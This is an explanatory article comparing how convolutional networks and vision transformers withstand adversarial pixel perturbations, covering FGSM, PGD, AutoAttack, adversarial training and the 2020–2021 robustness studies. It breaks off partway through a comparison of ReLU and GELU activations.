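# Convolutional and self-attention image classifiers under adversarial attack

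## How the two kinds of classifier work, and what an adversarial attack is

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled images sets the network's adjustable numbers, called weights. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and returns the class with the highest logit. Researchers test classifiers mostly on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and on CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures in ten classes.

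Most image classifiers are either convolutional networks or self-attention models. Each layer of a convolutional network applies a set of small filters, using the same filters at every position of its input. A self-attention model has layers that combine information from different positions, using weights computed from the image itself. The most common self-attention model is the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Convolutional networks became the dominant design for image recognition after 2012. Self-attention came from language processing and became a serious rival in 2020.

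Both designs can be fooled by an adversarial perturbation, a calculated change to a photograph that is too small to matter to a person but makes the network give the wrong label. Experiments are needed to determine whether one design resists these changes better than the other, and whether any difference comes from the design or the training. Understanding those experiments requires some knowledge of what each design does to an image and how an attacker computes a perturbation.

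### Convolution

Most ImageNet classifiers take an image 224 pixels high and 224 wide, with three values (red, green and blue) per pixel. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across this image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. Zhao, Jia and Koltun (2020), in *Exploring Self-attention for Image Recognition*, write the operation as

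$$(F * k)(p) = \sum_{s+t=p} F(s)\,k(t),$$

where $F$ is the image or the output of the previous layer, $k$ is the filter and $p$ is a position. Take a filter of three by three weights with −1 down one side, 0 in the middle and +1 down the other. On a uniformly grey area its output is zero, because the products cancel. Where a dark region meets a bright one along a vertical line, the output is large. Nobody designs these filters by hand: training sets the weights, and one layer holds dozens or hundreds of filters side by side.

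A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so a pattern that moves across the image produces the same output at its new position. This property is called translation equivariance. The network then applies an activation function, usually the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, stacked convolutions would amount to a single linear operation.

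In a convolutional network, each output depends on a region of the image that grows with depth. With 3×3 filters, an output of the first layer depends on 3×3 pixels, an output of the second on 5×5, and an output of the third on 7×7. At that rate, an output of the tenth layer would depend on a region only 21 pixels wide, so convolutional networks also halve the resolution at intervals, after which each step of the filter covers twice as many of the original pixels. Only the deeper layers can therefore combine information from distant parts of the image.

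The standard family of convolutional networks is the ResNet (residual network), in which each block of layers adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input. The 50 in ResNet-50 is the number of layers. After training, a ResNet applies the same filter weights to every image. Zhao and colleagues consider this a drawback because the way a convolution combines a neighbourhood cannot adapt to what the neighbourhood contains.

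### Self-attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the transformer, a network design for text, to images with as few changes as possible. Its base model with 16-pixel patches, ViT-B/16, cuts a 224×224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 non-overlapping patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 values, which a learned linear map turns into a token, the vector that represents the patch in the rest of the network. The model adds a learned position vector to each token because self-attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs. It also includes a class token, which does not represent any patch, and computes the class scores from this token after the last layer.

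Inside a self-attention layer, three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a relevance score for that pair. The softmax function converts the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(x)_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The new content of a token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole layer is

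$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise produce very large scores, for which the softmax has almost no gradient to learn from. ViT-B/16 runs twelve such operations, or heads, in parallel in each layer, with $d = 64$, and joins their results. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The model has twelve of these double layers.

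In a ViT, any token can draw on any other, so a patch in one corner can affect the token of the opposite corner in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image each head attends, on average, in trained models. Some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image, while others attended mostly to nearby patches, much as an early convolution does. The average distance grew with depth. Self-attention can also be local, as in the models Zhao and colleagues built, whose layers cover only a window of 3×3 or 7×7 positions.

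In all self-attention models, the mixing weights depend on the image, so a perturbation changes both the weights and the values that a layer mixes. In a convolution, it changes only the values.

### Other differences between a ViT and a ResNet

Any comparison of a ViT with a ResNet also compares design choices other than attention and convolution. A ViT first cuts the image into large separate blocks, while a ResNet starts with small overlapping filters. They also differ in normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range. A ResNet usually uses batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output with averages over a whole batch of training images. A ViT uses layer normalisation, which rescales each token with the average and spread of its own entries. A ResNet also uses the ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, while a ViT uses the GELU, a smooth curve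 of similar form.

Published models can also differ in how they were trained. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used two published models, a ResNet-101 and a ViT-B/16, that had the same defence against attacks. The ResNet was trained on a shorter schedule with SGD, the plain method of adjusting weights in small steps against the gradient. The ViT was trained for 300 passes through the data with AdamW, which sets a separate step size for each weight, and with stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The ViT also had about twice as many weights, 86.6 million against 44.5 million.

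Models called ResNets can also differ from one another. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the batch normalisation in theirs, and they trained some models on as many as 303 million images before the final training on ImageNet. Any of these differences could affect how easily a model is fooled, and only experiments that change one component at a time can separate their effects.

### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

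Croce and Hein (2020) formally define an adversarial image in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Let $x$ be an image that the classifier correctly assigns to class $c$. A valid image $z$ is adversarial if the classifier assigns it to a class other than $c$ and its distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget.

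The usual measure of distance is the $L_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

$$\|z - x\|_\infty = \max_i |z_i - x_i|.$$

Digital images commonly store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets a value of 100 become anything from 96 to 104, and every value in the image can change by that much at once. The main alternative, the $L_2$ norm, limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere.

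Budgets differ widely between studies, so a robustness score means very little without its budget. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) used a budget of one grey level, or 1/255, on ImageNet. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used 0.062 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to 16/255.

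Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the error. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model many times or compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it also fools the target. Mahmood and colleagues measure this transfer from model $i$ to model $j$ as the share of images, among those both models classify correctly, for which the perturbation computed on $i$ also fools $j$. Most of these attacks are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class.

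### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top \eta$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget the most damaging choice moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, so $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ inputs and an average absolute weight of $m$, the score then moves by

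$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n.$$

An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose the average absolute weight is 0.001, so that no single pixel has much effect on the score. With a budget of 4/255, the score moves by 4/255 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.4. If this score is the logit of one class and the other logits do not change, the odds of that class against any other change by a factor of more than ten.

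Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has an absolute value of 0.001 and each input moves up or down by 4/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.006. An adversarial change does more damage because its contributions all have the same sign and add up. The damage grows with the number of inputs, even when the largest change to any pixel stays the same.

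Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten threes from sevens. An attack with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits.

The same arithmetic may not explain why deep networks fail. A network with ReLUs is linear only within small regions of the space of possible images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones. It presents these findings as a refutation of the linear explanation. The example still shows how thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large one, but it does not establish that deep networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear.

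### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

For a deep network the attacker replaces the weight vector with a gradient. Training minimises a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the correct class $y$ of image $x$ a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows in which direction each pixel value should move to make the answer worse. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one full-sized step that way:

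$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

A one-step gradient attack requires only one gradient computation. It is limited because the gradient is accurate only near the starting image, and the best direction may change farther away.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

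$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted perturbations, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which sets any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two grey levels each, with a budget of eight levels. Seven such steps could change a pixel by fourteen levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within eight. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget.

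The extra steps make PGD a stronger attack than FGSM. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Knowing the network's weights makes a bigger difference than adding steps. When the attackers ran the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy and used the resulting images against the original network, its accuracy was 64.2%. When the copy had only ordinary training, the original's accuracy was 86.0%, close to its score on unaltered images.

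Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But Croce and Hein found that PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss can each make it fail, so that a model looks more robust than it is. The usual loss is the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this condition without changing any of the model's decisions. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model withstands an attack only because its gradients are useless to the attacker.

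Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One of them keeps the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built on

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}},$$

where the $z$ are logits and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and the third highest; a constant factor in the logits cancels out of this fraction. (AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.) The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients at all and tries out random square-shaped changes, so gradient masking cannot stop it.

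An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and accuracy can vary widely between attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) includes a face classifier that kept 88.8% accuracy under Square alone, 16.9% under FAB, 0.9% under each version of PGD, and 0% under the full set. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and, in all but two cases, got a lower accuracy than the papers had reported. They recommend it as a minimal test and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

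### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of images classified correctly before the attack that the model then misclassifies. Some studies calculate robust accuracy over all test images and others only over those the model classified correctly before the attack, so comparing their figures can be misleading. The ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues used classified 71.0% of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly before any attack, and its robust accuracy was 42.2% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Mahmood and colleagues attack only images that the model initially classifies correctly. By their method, the same network would have a robust accuracy of about 59%, and the attack success rate would be about 41%.

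Both figures depend on the attack. Under 100 steps of PGD, the same ResNet-101 kept 46.5% accuracy. Robust accuracy measured this way is always an upper limit, because an attack can fail on an image even when an adversarial perturbation exists.

The most dependable defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that its trainers attack afresh as the weights change. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

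$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which looks for the permitted perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss. The outer part is ordinary training, with the attacked image in place of the original. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a form that needs less computation, training on half clean images and half FGSM images of handwritten digits. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

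Training on a one-step attack works poorly at larger perturbation budgets. Mądry and colleagues found that networks can fit the narrow set of images that FGSM produces and remain defenceless against PGD, so they trained with PGD instead. They also found that robustness requires a bigger network than accuracy on unaltered images does. When trained against PGD, some of their small networks learned only to give the same answer for every image.

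Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. On average, they classified 73.1% of clean images correctly, about 8.5 percentage points fewer than ordinary models of matching architecture. Under attack at 4/255, they averaged 46.7%.

### Edges, contours, textures, shapes and frequencies

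Two perturbations with the same budget can look quite different, and describing them requires some terms from the study of vision. An edge is where brightness or colour changes sharply over a few pixels. A contour is a connected line of edges, typically outlining an object or one of its parts. Texture is the fine pattern of a surface, such as fur, bark or woven cloth, and stays recognisable in a small cut-out. Shape is the overall form of an object, given by how its contours are arranged, and is lost in such a cut-out.

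Spatial frequency measures how quickly brightness rises and falls across the image, in cycles per image width. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies represent fine detail. The highest frequency across an image 224 pixels wide is 112 cycles, at which neighbouring columns alternate between light and dark. A sharp edge needs both low and high frequencies, so a perturbation along edges is not the same as a high-frequency perturbation.

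## The first comparisons, 2020 to 2021: are self-attention models harder to fool?

In 2020 and 2021, four research groups attacked convolutional networks and self-attention models that had only ordinary training and no defence, and they reached conflicting conclusions. Zhao and colleagues found self-attention models much more robust. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, also found vision transformers harder to fool. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that model size and training data mattered, and Mahmood and colleagues found no advantage for self-attention models. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the groups attacked the models. The largest budget was about sixty times the smallest, and the attacks ranged from a single gradient step to the full AutoAttack set.

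### Local self-attention under a short attack

Zhao and colleagues worked before the vision transformer existed. They kept the general layout of a ResNet, including its batch normalisation and ReLUs, and replaced the convolutions with self-attention over a small window. They built two versions. In pairwise self-attention, the weight that position $i$ gives to a neighbour $j$ depends only on the contents of those two positions:

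$$y_i = \sum_{j \in R(i)} \alpha(x_i, x_j) \odot \beta(x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of features at position $i$, $R(i)$ is the window around it, $\beta$ is a learned linear map and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\alpha$ is a small learned network that returns a vector of weights, so different features of the same neighbour can have different weights, whereas a head in a ViT uses one weight for all of them. Like a ViT, the full network needs information about position, so Zhao and colleagues also gave $\alpha$ the relative position of $i$ and $j$.

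In patchwise self-attention, the weights depend on everything in the window and on how it is arranged:

$$y_i = \sum_{j \in R(i)} \alpha(x_{R(i)})_j \odot \beta(x_j).$$

If $\alpha$ returned the same output for every input, each position in the window would have a fixed weight, much as in a convolution. Zhao and colleagues therefore describe the patchwise form as a generalisation of convolution.

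They trained all their networks from scratch on ImageNet for 100 passes, with the same optimiser, schedule and augmentation. They then attacked the networks with white-box, targeted PGD, which could change each pixel value by up to eight grey levels, in either two steps of four levels or four steps of two. The results for the largest networks were as follows.

| Model | Weights | Clean accuracy | Attack success, 2 steps | Accuracy, 2 steps | Attack success, 4 steps | Accuracy, 4 steps |
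|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 76.9% | 19.5% | 49.3% | 82.5% | 11.8% |
| Pairwise | 17.6M | 76.9% | 13.1% | 49.1% | 63.7% | 21.8% |
| Patchwise | 20.5M | 78.2% | 12.1% | 55.1% | 62.0% | 24.8% |

The attack's success rate and the model's accuracy do not add up to 100% because the attack was targeted. After two steps, the ResNet gave 31.2% of the images a label that was neither correct nor the one the attacker wanted.

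Under a four-step attack, both self-attention networks were about twice as accurate as the ResNet, with fewer weights and the same training. After two steps, the pairwise network and the ResNet had almost the same accuracy. Even four steps is a very short attack, and more would probably have succeeded more often, since going from two steps to four raised the attack's success rate against the ResNet from 19.5% to 82.5%.

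Among the smaller networks, the self-attention model was still ahead when the attack came close to complete success, but by only about four points of accuracy. Four attack steps succeeded on 98.2% of images against ResNet-26 and on 90.1% against its pairwise self-attention counterpart, which left accuracies of 1.0% and 5.3%.

### Budgets near one grey level

Shao and colleagues used much stronger attacks with much smaller budgets. They ran 40-step PGD and AutoAttack on published models, using 1,000 ImageNet images and budgets of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 0.25 to 2.5 grey levels.

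Their fairest comparison is between DeiT-S, a small ViT whose training recipe needs no data beyond ImageNet, and a variant of ResNet-50. The two models have 22 and 25 million weights and classify 77.7% and 77.6% of clean images correctly. At the smallest budget, DeiT-S kept 48.9% accuracy under PGD and 30.2% under AutoAttack, against 28.2% and 13.2% for the ResNet. At three times that budget, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 1.2% for DeiT-S and 0.2% for the ResNet, and at a budget of 0.005 neither model classified any image correctly.

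Rounding pixel values to whole numbers erases a change of a quarter of a grey level, so an attacker could not save the altered image in an ordinary file. The result measures how sensitive the models are but has little bearing on security.

Shao and colleagues illustrate the advantage of transformers with a more striking pair. Under AutoAttack at the smallest budget, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and ShuffleNet, a convolutional network for mobile devices, kept 6.1%. But that ViT has 49 million weights to ShuffleNet's two million. It was also pre-trained (trained first on a larger collection) on 14 million images, while ShuffleNet was trained only on ImageNet.

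Their other results show no consistent ranking by architecture. Swin-S, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, kept 7.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget. VGG16, an older convolutional network, kept 16.7%. MLP-Mixer, which cuts the image into patches but uses no attention, kept 34.5%, more than DeiT-S. Training also made a large difference. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A ViT-B/16 trained this way without extra data kept 59.8%, compared with 39.8% for the standard ViT-B/16. That 20-point gap is larger than the 17-point gap between DeiT-S and the ResNet.

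Shao and colleagues attribute the advantage of plain ViTs to a weaker reliance on high-frequency patterns. The advantage nearly vanished when they tested the models with ADef, an attack that warps the image slightly instead of adding a perturbation to each pixel. ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy, and four convolutional networks kept between 10.8% and 11.8%.

Another of their tests involves no attack, and so cannot suffer from a weak one. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. When that label is frequent enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below a certain radius can change the answer:

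$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most frequent label and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.32. At a radius of 0.5, ViT-S/16 had a guaranteed accuracy of 39.7% and ResNet-50 had 26.8%. Each model used a denoiser, a separate network that cleans the noisy copies before they are classified. With the denoiser, the ViT classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly and the ResNet 47.8%, so most of the gap was present before any adversarial change.

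### Model size and pre-training data

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets pre-trained on the same data. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most one grey level. They used FGSM and eight steps of PGD, with a step size of an eighth of a level. The table gives the accuracy under PGD, with the ViT first in each pair. The suffix on a ResNet's name gives the width of its layers, so x3 means three times the usual width.

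| Pair and number of weights | ImageNet only (1.3M images) | ImageNet-21k (12.8M) | JFT-300M (300M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (86M), ResNet-101x1 (45M) | 14.3%, 2.0% | 10.3%, 10.5% | 5.4%, 8.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (86M), ResNet-50x3 (207M) | 17.2%, 4.8% | 15.9%, 13.0% | 9.5%, 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 (307M), ResNet-101x3 (401M) | 13.0%, 7.3% | 16.2%, 14.4% | 19.7%, 19.5% |
| ViT-L/32 (307M), ResNet-152x4 (965M) | 16.0%, 10.5% | 24.7%, 13.9% | 17.6%, 17.9% |

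When trained only on ImageNet, the ViT was more robust in every pair, even in the three where the ResNet had more weights. After pre-training on 300 million images, the ResNets were clearly more robust in two pairs. The other two pairs were effectively tied, since chance alone moves such scores by about a percentage point when there are 1,000 images.

From these results, Bhojanapalli and colleagues concluded that larger models and more pre-training data improve robustness. This fits the ResNets fairly well. Among those trained only on ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose with every increase in size, from 2.0% to 10.5%, and all four did better with ImageNet-21k. It fits the ViTs less well, because ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 both became less robust with each larger data set. ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack fell from 14.3% to 5.4%. Larger ViTs were more robust than smaller ones only after pre-training.

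Shao and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion about data. At their smallest perturbation budget, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept 8.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 13.2% for the variant without that pre-training. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Shao and colleagues used a different attack and a different pre-training method, which relied on partly labelled images. Neither result supports a general rule that more data makes a classifier harder to fool.

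### Budgets that break every model

Mahmood and colleagues allowed large perturbations, up to about eight grey levels on CIFAR-10 and sixteen on ImageNet. They attacked ViTs, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets with the same ImageNet-21k pre-training as the ViTs. For each model and attack, they used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly.

Besides FGSM and 20 steps of PGD, they ran several attacks designed to succeed where PGD might fail. The momentum iterative method (MIM) carries part of the earlier gradients into each new step, which helps it get past small irregularities in the loss. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the size of the change together with a penalty on the logits that reaches its minimum only when a wrong class leads by a chosen margin. APGD is one of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD.

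No ViT classified any image correctly under the Carlini–Wagner attack or APGD, on either data set. The highest ViT accuracy under PGD or MIM was 5.9%, which ViT-L/16 reached on CIFAR-10 under MIM. The convolutional networks did no better. On ImageNet, every model of either kind scored 0% under all four attacks.

The group also used BPDA, an attack that replaces layers with useless gradients with smooth approximations, to check for gradient masking in the self-attention layers. ViT-B/16 kept 7.3% accuracy on ImageNet under BPDA, but ordinary PGD had already reduced the same model to 0%, so an attacker could evidently use the ViT's gradients without approximating them.

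Only the weaker attacks still distinguished the models. Under FGSM on ImageNet, self-attention had no consistent advantage. ViT-B/16 kept 23.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 11.8%, but a large Big Transfer model, which is convolutional, kept 60.9%, far more than any ViT. Another Big Transfer model, BiT-M-R101x3, kept 85.2% under FGSM on CIFAR-10 but only 1.2% on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. PGD reduced its accuracy to 0% on both datasets.

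### Why attack strength changes the result

The table below lists ImageNet results from the four studies in order of budget. The results from Zhao and colleagues are for the pairwise network.

| Budget (grey levels) | Attack | Study | Convolutional network | Self-attention model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | PGD, 40 steps | Shao and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant, 28.2% | DeiT-S, 48.9% |
| 0.26 | AutoAttack | Shao and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant, 13.2% | DeiT-S, 30.2% |
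| 0.77 | PGD, 40 steps | Shao and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant, 3.2% | DeiT-S, 17.6% |
| 0.77 | AutoAttack | Shao and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant, 0.2% | DeiT-S, 1.2% |
| 1 | PGD, 8 steps | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | ResNet-101x1, 2.0% | ViT-B/16, 14.3% |
| 2.6 | PGD, 40 steps | Shao and colleagues | ResNet-50 variant, 0.4% | DeiT-S, 1.1% |
| 8 | Targeted PGD, 4 steps | Zhao and colleagues | ResNet-50, 11.8% | Pairwise, 21.8% |
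| 15.8 | FGSM, 1 step | Mahmood and colleagues | ResNet-50, 11.8% | ViT-B/16, 23.1% |
| 15.8 | PGD, 20 steps | Mahmood and colleagues | ResNet-50, 0.0% | ViT-B/16, 0.0% |

A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, so a model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Yet the table shows a ResNet-50 with 11.8% at eight grey levels and a closely related network with 0.4% at 2.6. The two networks are not identical, but by far the most likely explanation is that the four-step targeted attack missed perturbations that a longer, untargeted attack would have found. The self-attention network's 21.8% is probably too high for the same reason.

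A simple model shows how this can produce a gap. For each image, let $r$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. A perfect attack succeeds whenever $\varepsilon \geq r$. A weak attack wastes part of its budget and succeeds only when $\varepsilon \geq k r$, for some $k > 1$. Suppose that $k = 15$ and that, for every image, $r$ is 0.3 grey levels for model A and 0.6 for model B. The weak attack then needs 4.5 levels to fool A and 9 to fool B, so with a budget of 8 it always fools A and never fools B. A perfect attack would fool both with less than one level.

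In this example B really is less sensitive, and the weak attack exaggerates a small difference. But the factor $k$ can also differ between models. If both have $r = 0.5$, and the attack has $k = 10$ on A and $k = 20$ on B, the same budget again fools only A. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a model's adversarial images are distant or just harder to find.

In the early studies, a stronger attack sometimes reversed the order of two models. At their smallest perturbation budget, Shao and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy for Swin-S and 28.2% for the ResNet-50 variant under PGD. Under AutoAttack, Swin-S fell to 7.9% and the ResNet to 13.2%. The ranking from 40-step PGD was therefore wrong for these two models, even though the group had checked that more PGD steps did not close the gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18.

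Bhojanapalli and colleagues found the opposite reversal. After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, ResNet-152x4 kept 47.2% accuracy under FGSM and ViT-L/32 kept 41.6%, but under PGD the ResNet kept 13.9% and the ViT 24.7%. They suggest that because the ViT's first layer maps a whole patch at once, its first gradient forms a pattern coordinated over a larger area. A single step would then do relatively more damage to a ViT, and further steps would remove the difference.

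Strong attacks can also hide differences. When two models both score 0% at sixteen grey levels, the smallest successful perturbation is below sixteen levels for every image tested, but it could still be twice as large for one model as for the other. Mahmood and colleagues' zeros are therefore consistent with DeiT-S's lead at a quarter of a level. Mahmood and colleagues are still right that a self-attention model without adversarial training gives no protection against a capable white-box attacker with an ordinary perturbation budget. Shao and colleagues' own results support this, since every model they tested was at or near zero by 2.6 levels.

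### Which comparisons were fair

According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the weaknesses of transformers, the early claims often rested on comparisons of large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. That is true of the comparison between ViT-S/16 and ShuffleNet, but Zhao and colleagues matched the data and the training recipe, and their self-attention networks were smaller than the ResNets. Most of their self-attention layers did cover 7×7 positions, however, while a standard ResNet uses 3×3 filters. The main weakness of their evidence is the attack, because it shows only that a few targeted steps fooled the self-attention networks less often.

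Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs and ResNets pre-trained on the same data but did not match their sizes. The ResNet was larger in three of the four pairs, so size cannot explain why the ViT scored higher in all four when the models were trained only on ImageNet. Mahmood and colleagues also matched the pre-training of their ViTs and Big Transfer models, but every score was zero, so the matching made no difference.

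The best evidence for an advantage at small budgets is the comparison between DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 variant. The two models were similar in size, used the same data, had almost equal clean accuracy and were tested with a strong attack, but their training recipes differed. Shao and colleagues used each model as its designers had tuned it, because they thought a common recipe could favour one architecture. That is reasonable for choosing between published models, but it leaves open whether the 17-point gap comes from self-attention or from the recipe. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected to the early comparisons for this reason in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, and retrained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under more equal conditions.

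## Giving both kinds the same training

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size, from scratch on ImageNet for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images. DeiT-S normally trains for 300 epochs, so they dropped three techniques from its usual recipe that would have restrained the model too much on the shorter schedule. DeiT-S then reached 76.8% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.9%.

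The two training recipes still differed. Bai and colleagues trained the ResNet with SGD and used only weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero, to limit overfitting. They trained DeiT-S with AdamW and kept three strong kinds of augmentation because the model overfits without them. RandAugment applies random operations such as rotations and colour changes, MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

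Under AutoAttack with a budget of about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and the ResNet kept 17.8%. This gap of about four points is much smaller than the 17 points Shao and colleagues found, which suggests that much of the earlier lead came from training, although the two groups used different versions of the ResNet. With a budget of four grey levels (4/255), neither model classified any image correctly.

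### Adversarial training and the activation function

To compare the models at 4/255, Bai and colleagues trained both adversarially, using a single PGD step to make each training image. This worked for the ResNet, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. They concluded that combining strong augmentation with adversarial perturbations made the training images too hard to learn from.

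They solved this by gradually increasing the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's distortion setting from 1 to 9. With this schedule, DeiT-S reached about 44% under the same attack.

DeiT-S now led the ResNet by eight points under 100 steps of PGD. Bai and colleagues then replaced the ResNet's ReLUs with GELUs, the activation function in DeiT-S, and the lead disappeared.

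| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 38.70% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 44.01% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 43.95% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

The two functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x),$$

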